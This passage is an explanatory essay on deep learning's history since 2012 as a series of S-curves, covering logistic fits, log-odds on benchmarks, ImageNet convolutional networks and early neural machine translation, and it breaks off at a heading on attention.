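# Deep learning since 2012 as a series of S-curves

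## S-curves and the claim that deep learning is a series of them

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that builds programs out of large neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes the results to the next. Training means adjusting the weights a little at a time so that the network's outputs on example data come closer to the right ones. Training finds weights that let a network recognise a cat or translate a sentence, so nobody has to write down the rules for doing so. Researchers compare networks on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with known answers, and usually report the percentage a network gets right. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train or run a network. It requires electricity,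 and besides data it is the main thing a laboratory can buy more of.

The modern period of deep learning began in 2012, when AlexNet, a network that identifies objects in photographs, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. One account divides the history since then into five methods: convolutional networks for images; translation networks that use a mechanism called attention; transformers, which are built around attention and were trained on ever more text; further training of those models on human feedback; and models that use extra compute to reason before they answer. In this account, each method followed an S-curve, a path of progress that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, and the next replaced it as the leading method.

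Older technologies have also advanced through a series of S-curves. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 blog essay from Astral Codex Ten, gives the airspeed record as an example. Engines went through three or four generations, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets. Each type improved until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next type. If deep learning works the same way, a slowdown in one method is poor evidence of a slowdown in the field, and further progress depends on a supply of new methods that could run out.

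### The logistic function

The standard S-curve is the logistic function:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(-r(t - t0)))

P(t) is performance at time t. K is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but does not pass. The growth rate r sets how steep the curve is, and e is the constant, about 2.718. The inflection point is at time t0, when performance is half the ceiling and growth is fastest. With K = 100, r = 1 per year and t0 = 2020, performance is 50 in 2020, 73 in 2021 and 88 in 2022.

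The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised the function in the 1830s to describe populations that run short of food or space. His growth law, dP/dt = rP(1 - P/K), is equivalent to the formula. Growth is proportional to the current population, P, multiplied by the share of the ceiling, K, that is still unfilled. Early on, that share is close to one and growth is nearly exponential. Near the ceiling, the remaining distance shrinks by a nearly constant percentage each year.

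Forecasters can therefore learn almost nothing about the ceiling from early data. While P is small compared with K, the formula reduces to K·e^(r(t - t0)), and a curve with twice the ceiling and an inflection point 0.69/r years later passes through practically the same points. This problem has already affected AI forecasts. METR, a research organisation, tracks the length of task that AI systems can complete. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to its data and placed the inflection point in the past, but the next model released did not follow the predicted flattening, as an Astral Codex Ten essay recounted. The essay recommends modelling whatever drives the trend and, failing that, expecting the trend to last about as long again as it already has. For a trend that began in 2019, that rule gives a median of seven more years and a 22% chance of less than two. The rule is for people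 who know nothing else about the process, but forecasters know at least something about chips and data.

### Why a percentage score draws an S by itself

Most benchmarks report a percentage, which cannot pass 100. That alone is enough to bend the line. To see the effect, convert the share of right answers, p, into log-odds, the logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong: ln(p / (1 - p)). Log-odds have no maximum. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 98.2% has log-odds of 4. Suppose that a method improves by exactly one unit of log-odds every year, without ever slowing:

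| Year | Log-odds | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -4 | 1.8% | |
| 1 | -3 | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| 2 | -2 | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| 3 | -1 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 6 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 |

The score traces a perfect logistic curve, but an S-shaped benchmark record does not by itself show that a method is exhausted. In year 8 the ratio of right answers to wrong ones grew by the same factor of 2.7 as in every other year, and the share of wrong answers fell by more than half, even though the last column makes the method look exhausted after year 5. If the method were really becoming exhausted, its yearly gains in log-odds would shrink, with the log-odds rising from, say, 1 to 2, then to 2.5 and 2.7. Those values correspond to scores of 73%, 88%, 92% and 94%, which look much like the steady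 case on an ordinary chart.

Even when scores are plotted as log-odds, a bend near the top or bottom of the curve may come from the test. If 6% of a test's official answers are wrong, a flawless system scores about 94%, so log-odds level off at about 2.75 as systems improve. At the bottom, guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test already scores about 25%. Such bends therefore need checking against a harder test.

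Real records are also short, which makes their shape hard to establish. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted three kinds of curve to language models' best scores over time on five benchmarks, using seven to ten data points for each. A logistic curve fit best on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with ceilings of 94% and 92% respectively. A straight line fit best on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH. A Gompertz curve, which is an asymmetric S-curve, fit best on HumanEval, a programming test, but its ceiling was 104%, above the maximum possible score of 100%.

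The differences between the fits were mostly tiny. Krakauer compared them by AIC, a measure of how closely a curve fits the data, with a penalty for extra parameters, where lower is better. On MMLU, the logistic, Gompertz and straight-line fits scored 25.9, 26.1 and 27.0. Statisticians usually don't consider gaps that small a reason to prefer one fit over another. Only the GPQA Diamond results are strong evidence against the straight line, which scored 29.6 to the logistic's 16.7. The logistic and Gompertz fits scored about the same there too.

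The choice of S-shaped formula matters because each implies a different mechanism. *EdgeBench* (2026), a study of how AI systems learn from the environments they work in, found that several such formulas fitted its results almost equally well, and chose between them by mechanism. If y is the share of the maximum score, a logistic growth law makes the rate of progress proportional to y(1 - y), so what the system has unlocked helps it to unlock what remains. A Gompertz law replaces (1 - y) with ln(1/y) and describes a process whose driving force weakens as it matures. A formula with no levelling-off fitted by far the worst. With enough data, then, a fit can show that progress levelled off, but it seldom identifies the mechanism responsible.

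Krakauer calls a benchmark saturated when the best models approach its ceiling, scoring above roughly 90%, and the spread between models of the same date vanishes. The benchmark can then no longer rank them. Saturation of a method is different, because a method can keep improving for years after its most commonly used benchmark can no longer measure the gains.

### Time or effort on the horizontal axis

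The business scholars who popularized the technology S-curve did not all draw it the same way. In a 1986 book, Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, plotted performance against effort, meaning the money and engineering work put into a technology. Many later charts use time, which is easier to measure. Clayton Christensen, who studied computer disk drive makers in 1992, found that firms got very different performance out of the same component technology before abandoning it. An apparent ceiling could therefore mark the point where a firm had stopped trying to improve the technology.

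The choice of horizontal axis can create or hide a plateau. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds one unit of log-odds. A laboratory that multiplies its compute by ten each year gains one unit a year. If chips run short and the same increase takes two years, yearly progress halves, even though each tenfold increase still adds one unit. Conversely, a method with falling returns can appear to progress steadily over time while spending on it accelerates.

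The same returns to effort can correctly be described as steady or as falling, depending on how effort is plotted. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave an invented but typical example in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. A model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. Amodei presented this as smooth improvement, and it is a straight line on an axis where each step multiplies spending by ten. In plain dollars, returns fall steeply, because the first extra 20 percentage points cost $9 million and the next 20 cost $90 million.

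Efficiency gains can make a curve plotted against dollars bend at a different date from one plotted against arithmetic operations, because the first reflects all of the gains and the second only some. In Amodei's example, an idea that doubles efficiency cuts the price of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million. He estimated in 2020 that such ideas together multiplied efficiency by about 1.68 a year, and by early 2025 he guessed the figure was about four.

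### What counts as a paradigm

The word "paradigm" in this sense goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn described scientists as working for long stretches on puzzles within a shared framework, until failures accumulate and a rival framework replaces it. The economist Giovanni Dosi applied the idea to technology in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982).

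*Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) describes a technological paradigm as a body of knowledge, much of it unwritten, and a shared sense of how to do things and improve them. A paradigm usually includes a basic model of the product, which engineers refine. Refinements to an aeroplane, for example, change its wing load, take-off weight, speed and range. A trajectory is the path of improvement on measures like these as engineers work through the opportunities the paradigm offers. Cimoli and Dosi expected trajectories to stay regular even when prices and markets change, but to break when the underlying knowledge changes radically.

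We can therefore recognise a new paradigm by checking whether practitioners now draw on different knowledge and try to improve a different thing, without relying on the shape of a performance chart. By this standard, deep learning as a whole is a single paradigm, because practitioners have kept building neural networks and training them by small corrections to the weights. A sub-paradigm is a shared way of making progress within that paradigm, with its own method, its own thing to scale and its own measure of success.

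Kuhn's picture of replacement fits these units badly, because a reasoning model still has a pretrained transformer inside it, whereas a turbojet has no propeller engine inside it. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Amodei described the training of reasoning models as a second stage that starts from an ordinary pretrained model. TheSequence's *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning* (2026) likewise observes that nearly every leading model in 2026 still has a transformer in it, and that the headline gains come from data, reinforcement learning, tools and memory. Cimoli and Dosi's description of technological learning as "local and cumulative" comes closer. Saying that one sub-paradigm gave way to another can therefore only mean that the largest gains moved elsewhere while the old method stayed in use.

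### Who divides the history, and into how many parts

Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper and co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed the coarsest division. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the years from roughly 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from roughly 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought the field had now returned to research, "just with big computers". He distinguishes the ages by how people spend their effort. Before 2020, researchers tinkered and looked for interesting results. Then came scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that give a model's error from its size, data or compute, and GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. Together they gave companies a recipe that reliably turned more data and compute into better results. Sutskever said that companies loved this recipe because it was a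 low-risk way to invest, and that soon everyone was doing the same thing.

An age in Sutskever's sense can include more than one S-curve. His division puts image networks and attention in one age and two kinds of scaling in the next. He told Patel that the field had already moved from scaling pretraining to scaling reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and learns from rewards.

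Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founding researchers, divides the history by stage of training, and only for large language models (LLMs). *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) lists the stages that every laboratory used at the start of that year: pretraining from about 2020, then supervised finetuning on example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback, both from about 2022. During 2025 laboratories added another major stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which the model practises on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Karpathy called the two stages from 2022 thin and short because they use little compute, whereas the new one could run for far longer and used compute that laboratories had meant for pretraining. Models in 2025 stayed about the same size, while their reinforcement learning runs grew much longer.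 This is some evidence that progress moved from a pretraining curve to a curve for reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, with the two stages from 2022 hardly forming a curve.

Amodei had made a similar distinction eleven months earlier. He separated efficiency gains, which shift an existing curve, from paradigm changes, which change what is being scaled or add a new kind of scaling. By his account, companies mainly scaled pretrained models from 2020 to 2023, with "a tiny bit of other training on top", and in 2024 the focus shifted to reinforcement learning that teaches models to write out chains of thought. Spending on this was still so small that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, as we would expect on the lower part of an S-curve.

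Others divide the period more finely. Krakauer splits February 2019 to 2025 into four epochs. Two of them fall between March 2023 and September 2024 and are defined partly by how many laboratories were competing. Sebastian Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, names a different focus for each year from 2022 to 2025, in addition to steady growth in pretraining. The researcher Jack Morris counts four breakthroughs. Lu and colleagues, in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), fit logistic curves to the number of active research ideas after three breakthroughs: AlexNet, the transformer and LLMs.

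Set against the five-part history, the main divisions line up like this:

| | Images and attention | Pretraining | Human feedback | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, to Patel | one age of research | age of scaling | no separate age | a switch within the age of scaling |
| Karpathy | outside the scope | a stage | a thin stage | a major stage |
| Amodei | outside the scope | a paradigm | a small addition to pretraining | a paradigm |
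| Krakauer | outside the scope | spread over three epochs | part of the first epoch | fourth epoch |
| Raschka | outside the scope | constant background | focus of 2022 | focus of 2025 |

None of them recognises all five curves. They agree most about reasoning, which each treats as a real change. Amodei and Krakauer date it to 2024. Karpathy credits OpenAI's o1 with the first demonstration late that year, but felt the difference only with its successor, o3, in 2025. Human feedback has the weakest claim to be a separate curve, at least if the test is how much compute it absorbed. They disagree partly because Sutskever was describing a research culture and Karpathy a production process. Neither was counting S-curves, and nobody can settle the count without fixed rules for where a curve begins and ends.

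### Dating a curve

Four terms supply those rules. The *precursor* is the first publication of the idea behind a curve. *Take-off* is the first result that beats the previous best approach on a shared measure and redirects other groups' work. The two can be decades apart. Sutskever told Patel that some researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but could run only very small demonstrations, which convinced nobody. Patel pointed out that even the transformer did not become famous at once; people adopted it as it proved effective at higher and higher levels of compute. Dating a curve from its precursor would make almost every method look slow and make a shortage of computers look like a shortage of ideas.

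*Saturation* is a lasting fall in the gain per unit of time or effort, measured on a scale with no built-in maximum. For percentage scores, that scale is log-odds. The fall must be lasting because temporary dips are common and observers are quick to mistake them for saturation. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of official solar power forecasts, which year after year predicted a levelling-off that did not happen. Saturation can only be dated safely some years later, so any date for the newest methods is provisional. Where the time and effort axes give different dates, both should be recorded.

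The *gap* is the time from one curve's saturation to the next curve's take-off. If one method saturates in 2016 and its successor takes off in 2018, the gap is two years. If the successor instead takes off in 2015, the gap is minus one year, which is an overlap. A negative gap between methods for different tasks needs careful interpretation. Image recognition and translation, for example, had separate research groups and benchmarks, so neither field had to wait for the other to finish.

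These dates let us test the S-curve account by asking three questions. The first is whether the methods were distinct, each with its own thing to scale and its own measure of success, or whether each only made its predecessor more efficient, as in Amodei's shifted curves. The second is how fast each method saturated after take-off, if it did, since a method that never slowed has no completed S. The third is how long the gaps between methods were. Long gaps would leave visible plateaus in the record of the whole field. If the gaps were short or negative, a series of stalling methods could add up to a line that looks smooth, and we couldn't tell from that line alone whether there was a series or a single method that kept working.

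## 2012 to 2017: convolutional networks for images

Progress in image recognition is unusually well recorded because one contest measured it every year. From 2010 to 2017, teams in the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge wrote programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, such as "pier", "barbershop" and "Saharan horned viper". As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, every team trained its program on the same set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and the organisers scored all the programs on one separate test set. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images that online workers had labelled by hand.

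The contest's main measure was top-5 error, the share of test photographs whose official label is not among the program's five best guesses. Top-1 error considers only the best guess, so it is always at least as high.

### Convolution, shared weights and pooling

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel, usually in red, green and blue. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, known as filters, across the photograph. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the results. For a filter w and a single-colour image x, the output at position (i, j) is:

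y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b)

The sum runs over the filter's rows a and columns b. For example, a 3 × 3 filter with -1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right detects vertical edges. On an evenly lit patch, the terms cancel and the output is 0. Where a dark area of brightness 0 meets a bright area of brightness 1 on its right, the output is 3. In a real network, training determines the filter's weights.

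A convolutional network applies the same filter weights at every position in the image. This builds in the assumption that an edge or a wheel looks much the same wherever it appears, and makes the network far smaller. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, or about 35,000 weights. A layer with the same inputs and outputs but a separate weight for every connection would need about 38 billion.

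Pooling then shrinks the output. The usual kind, max pooling, keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so the result changes little when an object shifts by a pixel or two. After training, the first layer's filters mostly detect edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine these outputs over wider areas and respond to particular kinds of object.

Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits by 1990. The networks could not handle large photographs for another two decades, because that required more computing power and more labelled examples than anyone had.

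### What AlexNet combined

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network with five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million weights. Most of the techniques it used already existed, but the University of Toronto team made them work together at a larger scale.

One ingredient was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each neuron in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple function. Older networks often used tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens for large inputs. On the flat part, changing a weight barely changes the output, so training is slow. The ReLU, f(x) = max(0, x), keeps positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. In a test on small images, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than the same network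 with tanh.

Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were made for video games and can perform many multiplications at once. The network was too big for the three gigabytes of memory on one chip, so they put half the filters on each and let the chips exchange data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the photographs. The two-chip network's top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-chip network with half as many filters in each convolutional layer.

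Even 1.2 million photographs were too few to prevent a network with 60 million weights from overfitting, which means memorising its training examples without learning features that carry over to new ones. Dropout, then a recent invention, reduces overfitting by switching off each neuron in chosen layers with a probability of one half whenever the network processes a training example, so that no neuron can depend on any particular other neuron. At test time all the neurons are on and their outputs are halved. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it AlexNet overfitted badly. The team also trained on random crops and mirror images of each photograph.

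In the 2012 contest, an average of five such networks had a top-5 error of 16.4%. The runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features, had an error of 26.2%. AlexNet's often-cited error of 15.3% comes from an entry that also used ImageNet photographs from outside the contest's training set.

Krizhevsky and colleagues expected further gains to come "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". GPUs got faster, but the contest's standard training set stayed the same size, and most of the effort over the next five years went into designing the networks.

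### Deeper networks

Removing any one of AlexNet's convolutional layers made it perform worse, which suggested that more layers would help. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, tested this with VGG, a family of networks that all used 3 × 3 filters but had different numbers of layers. Three such layers in a row cover a 7 × 7 area. If each layer has C channels, meaning the outputs of C filters, the three layers need 27C² weights, whereas a single layer of 7 × 7 filters needs 49C². They also apply the ReLU three times instead of once, so they can represent more complicated patterns. Error fell as the networks grew from 11 layers, then levelled off at 19.

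GoogLeNet beat VGG in the 2014 contest with 22 layers and 12 times fewer weights than AlexNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built it from Inception modules, which apply 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters side by side and join the results. To save weights and computation, 1 × 1 filters first reduce the number of channels. For example, one early module applies 32 filters of size 5 × 5 to an input with 192 channels. Applying them directly would take 153,600 weights, but first reducing the input to 16 channels brings the total to 15,872. Szegedy and colleagues credited the field's recent progress mainly to new ideas and better designs, and less to hardware, data or model size.

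Adding still more layers made ordinary networks worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a top-1 error of 28.5% for a plain 34-layer network, against 27.9% for an 18-layer one. The deeper network also did worse on the training photographs, so overfitting was not the cause. In principle it should have done at least as well, since it could copy the 18-layer network and have the extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but training failed to find that solution.

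Their remedy, the residual connection, adds a block's input x to its output:

y = x + F(x)

Here F(x) is whatever the layers in the block compute. If the block should ideally return x unchanged, training only has to push F(x) towards zero, which is easier than learning to reproduce x through several layers. With these connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network's hardly changed. Kaiming He and colleagues then trained ResNet, a 152-layer network that needed fewer operations per image than the 19-layer VGG. The averaged predictions of several ResNets won the 2015 contest.

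VGG had therefore levelled off at 19 layers because of the training method. In hindsight, this looks like a small S-curve inside the larger one. But residual connections may have mattered less for accuracy than ResNet's success suggests. In *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning*, Szegedy (2016) added them to Inception networks and found that training became much faster. The new networks were only slightly more accurate than networks that used similar amounts of computation but lacked the connections.

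SENet, the 2017 winner, lets a network strengthen the channels that matter for a given image and weaken the rest. Its blocks, introduced by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017) in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, average each channel over the whole image, feed the averages through two small layers to get a number between 0 and 1 for each channel, and multiply the channel by that number. Adding these blocks to a 50-layer ResNet increased its operations by 0.26% and brought its accuracy close to that of a 101-layer ResNet, which needs almost twice as many operations.

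### The contest record in log-odds

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) gives the official results up to 2014, and the ResNet and SENet papers give the rest. The table converts each error rate into log-odds. The 2012 error of 16.4%, for example, becomes ln(83.6 / 16.4) = 1.63. The yearly gains use unrounded values.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
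|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and Illinois | 28.2% | 0.93 | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 1.06 | 0.12 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 1.63 | 0.57 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 2.02 | 0.39 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 2.63 | 0.61 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | 3.30 | 0.66 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% | 3.48 | 0.18 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% | 3.77 | 0.29 |

Measured in log-odds, progress did not slow through 2015, and ResNet's gain that year was the largest of all. The yearly drop in error shrank in percentage points, from 9.4 in 2012 to about 5 in each of the next two years and 3.1 in 2015, but only because the score cannot exceed 100%.

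Progress slowed after 2015. Log-odds rose by an average of 0.56 a year from 2011 to 2015 and by 0.24 a year over the next two years. At the earlier pace, the 2017 winner, SENet, would have had an error of about 1.2%, roughly half its actual error. Two yearly gains are limited evidence, but another result also points to a slowdown. Szegedy reported an error of 3.08% in February 2016, and the winner of that year's contest, months later, improved on it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

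A shortage of compute probably does not explain the change. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the compute used to train notable vision systems doubled about every six months from 2009 to 2022. If the contest winners followed that trend, each doubling added about 0.28 units of log-odds up to 2015 and 0.12 afterwards. Progress would then have slowed per doubling of compute as well as per year. The assumption is a big one, because the trend is based on 25 systems and the winners may not have followed it.

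The slowdown began soon after networks passed the usual estimate of human performance. A person who labelled 1,500 of the test images had a top-5 error of 5.1%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a network with 4.94% in February 2015, ten months before the ResNet paper. Many of the human errors came from confusing similar categories, including the contest's 120 breeds of dog, or from not realising that a category existed. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about vision in general, as the paper acknowledged, and there is no reason to expect error rates to level off near the human score.

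### How sharp the start was

How far AlexNet jumped ahead of earlier progress depends on the scale used to measure error. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, by AI Impacts, compared it with progress from 2010 to 2011. AlexNet was three years ahead of that trend in raw error, four years ahead in the logarithm of the error and six years ahead in its reciprocal. The same calculation in log-odds gives just under four years. AI Impacts was looking for jumps of more than ten years, and AlexNet fell short on every scale. But the earlier trend is based on only two contests, so all of these figures are uncertain.

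Progress also sped up. The winners gained 0.12 in log-odds in 2011 and averaged more than four times that per year over the next four years. The older methods had stopped improving by 2012, when the runner-up, which still used them, did slightly worse than the 2011 winner.

The networks had been growing more gradually. *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, a study by the research group Epoch AI of 139 systems built since 1952, found no jump in the growth of model size in 2011 and 2012. It concluded, with little confidence, that neural networks had been improving steadily and overtook other methods around that time. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, but without a sudden jump in its level.

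Sevilla and colleagues would date the start of deep learning to 2010. They point out that researchers had trained convolutional networks on GPUs since at least 2006 and had built networks about as deep as AlexNet by 2010. Before AlexNet, Dan Cireşan and colleagues had used deep convolutional networks to beat every traditional method in a contest to recognise traffic signs. Speech recognition researchers were also turning to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012.

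Gradual progress can produce a sharp turn in the contest record because the record contains only each year's best entry. A method can improve for years without affecting the record, but once it overtakes the leader, the record follows its faster trend. AlexNet's first-year jump may therefore include progress that convolutional networks had already made elsewhere.

AlexNet did abruptly change other groups' work. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the vast majority of ImageNet entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks. Twenty-four teams entered that year, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and 36 entered in 2014. The previous section's definition of take-off requires a result to redirect other groups, so by that definition the curve took off in 2012.

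### Whether the method or the benchmark ran out

Wrong labels in the test set could still explain the slowdown in log-odds. If some official labels would not appear in any sensible list of five guesses, error has a floor, f, and we should measure progress by the distance to that floor, as ln((1 - e) / (e - f)), where e is the error. With a floor of 1%, the average yearly gain is 0.63 up to 2015 and 0.37 afterwards, so the slowdown is smaller but remains. With a floor of 1.8%, the gains are 0.72 and 0.69, and the slowdown practically disappears, but four-fifths of SENet's remaining errors would have to be unavoidable.

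ImageNet has many bad labels. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues asked trained annotators to relabel the validation set, the 50,000 photographs that researchers use to compare networks. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the photographs showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Top-5 error can still be lower than the share of wrong labels, as SENet's 2.3% was, because a network's five guesses can often include the official label along with better ones.

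Networks can also learn the habits of the people who made the labels. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, had several models propose labels for the validation photographs and asked five people to judge each proposal. They counted a network's best guess as correct if it matched any label the raters had accepted. Each extra point of accuracy on the old labels corresponded to 0.86 extra points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the networks they tested, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

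Photographs labelled "desktop computer" show how this can happen. Most also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are separate categories. A system that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official one about 30% of the time, but two of the best networks matched it 71% of the time. They had evidently learned which of several correct answers ImageNet's labellers tended to give. So some of the later progress was in predicting ImageNet's labels, and the real slowdown may have been larger than the contest record suggests.

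Networks had not simply become tuned to ImageNet's test images through years of reuse. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) tested them on new photographs, collected by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by about 12%, but it had a linear relationship with accuracy on the old test, and improvements on the old photographs carried over fully to the new ones. Later work traced the fall to a statistical bias in how the researchers had selected the new photographs.

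The two findings are compatible because each team changed a different part of the test. Recht and colleagues used new photographs but kept the labelling procedure, so a network that had learned the labellers' habits kept its advantage. Beyer and colleagues relabelled the original photographs, which took much of that advantage away. Volkov and colleagues likewise note that the problems with ImageNet's labels recur at a similar rate in the newer test set.

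By 2020, two networks predicted the new labels better than the original ImageNet labels did. The old labels were becoming too poor to rank the best networks, but the method still had room to improve, since those networks got about 9% of the photographs wrong by the new standard. The contest's organisers had retired its classification task after 2017.

Convolutional networks also kept getting more efficient. SENet's blocks had provided much of the benefit of doubling a network's operations while adding almost no computation, and researchers continued to find ways to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy with less computation.

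The main rival to convolution in image recognition came from language research. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention, which lets every patch draw on information from every other. Vision transformers took the lead for a time, but in 2022 ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network that borrowed some of their design choices, matched the leading ones on ImageNet. This suggests that convolution itself had not reached a ceiling.

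*Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) cites a controlled 2024 study by Conwell and colleagues, who compared the internal activity of many networks with activity in the human visual system. Under matched training conditions, convolutional networks and vision transformers resembled the brain about equally well. The training task and images affected the resemblance more than the design did. Resemblance to the brain is a different measure from accuracy, so this is only indirect evidence about convolution's ceiling.

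### Dates for this curve

The precursor is LeCun's work on digit recognition from around 1990, and take-off came more than 20 years later, in 2012. Saturation on ImageNet is best dated to the end of 2015, after ResNet and about three years of fast progress, because log-odds gains more than halved over the next two years. This date is provisional because only two more contests followed, and most of the slowdown would disappear if top-5 error had a high enough floor. The date also applies only to accuracy on ImageNet, since convolutional networks kept getting more efficient and were competitive again in 2022.

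## 2014 to 2018: attention in machine translation

A translation program has to produce a whole sentence, often with a different length and word order from the original, while the ImageNet networks only had to choose from a fixed list of labels. Until 2014 the best translation programs were phrase-based. They stored translations of short phrases, with probabilities estimated from large collections of translated text, and searched for the most likely way to combine them. Neural networks overtook these programs in about two years, and this work led to the transformer in 2017.

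### How BLEU scores a translation

In 2014, the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) published a test of about 3,000 sentences from news articles, and most groups reported results on it. WMT also supplied about 36 million pairs of sentences for training English-French systems and 4.5 million for English-German.

The usual measure, BLEU, compares a program's output with a human translation known as the reference. For n from 1 to 4, let p_n be the share of n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. Then:

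BLEU = 100 · B · (p_1 · p_2 · p_3 · p_4)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for short output. If the output has c words and the reference has r, B is e^(1 - r/c) when c is less than r, and 1 otherwise. Suppose the reference is "the old cat sat on the mat" and a program writes "the old cat sat on a mat". The four shares are 6/7, 4/6, 3/5 and 2/4, so one harmless change of article lowers the BLEU score from 100 to 64. Researchers reduce this noise by pooling the counts over the whole test, but even an excellent translator rarely chooses the same words as the reference, so the practical ceiling is well below 100, and nobody knows exactly where. Log-odds are of little help here, because they are based on a scale where a flawless system scores 100.

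### One vector for a whole sentence

A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time. It represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, and updates another vector, the hidden state, after each word:

h_t = f(x_t, h_(t-1))

Here x_t is the current word and h_(t-1) is the hidden state after the previous one. An encoder-decoder model joins two such networks. The encoder reads the source sentence, and its final hidden state becomes the starting point for the decoder, which writes the translation word by word. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) used such a model to score phrases in a phrase-based translation program.

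Three months later, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, translated whole sentences without a phrase-based program. They used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which are recurrent networks with gates that help the hidden state retain information over many steps. Each network had 384 million weights and took about ten days to train on eight GPUs. It compressed every sentence, long or short, into 8,000 numbers. An ensemble that averaged the predictions of five networks scored 34.8 on English-French, compared with 33.3 for a standard phrase-based program and 37.0 for the best one.

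Smaller networks that compressed each sentence into one vector translated long sentences badly. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, found that their encoder-decoder scored 21.0 on sentences of 10 to 20 words but only 13.9 on sentences of all lengths. The phrase-based program scored 32.0 and 33.3 on the same sets. The network translated one long sentence, about keeping licensed cannabis shops away from schools and playgrounds, into French as a remark about children's rights and a blood-collection company. Cho and colleagues suggested that the vector was too small to hold a long sentence, so the network dropped some of its content. They had trained it only on sentences of up to 30 words, which may also explain part of the failure.

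Sutskever and colleagues had little trouble with long sentences, apparently because they fed in the source words in reverse order. This alone raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6. Reversal puts the first source words close to the first translated words, which gives the network some easy pairs to learn first, though the average distance between a word and its translation stays the same. A larger network and reversed input could therefore reduce the handicap of using a single vector.

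### Attention, step by step

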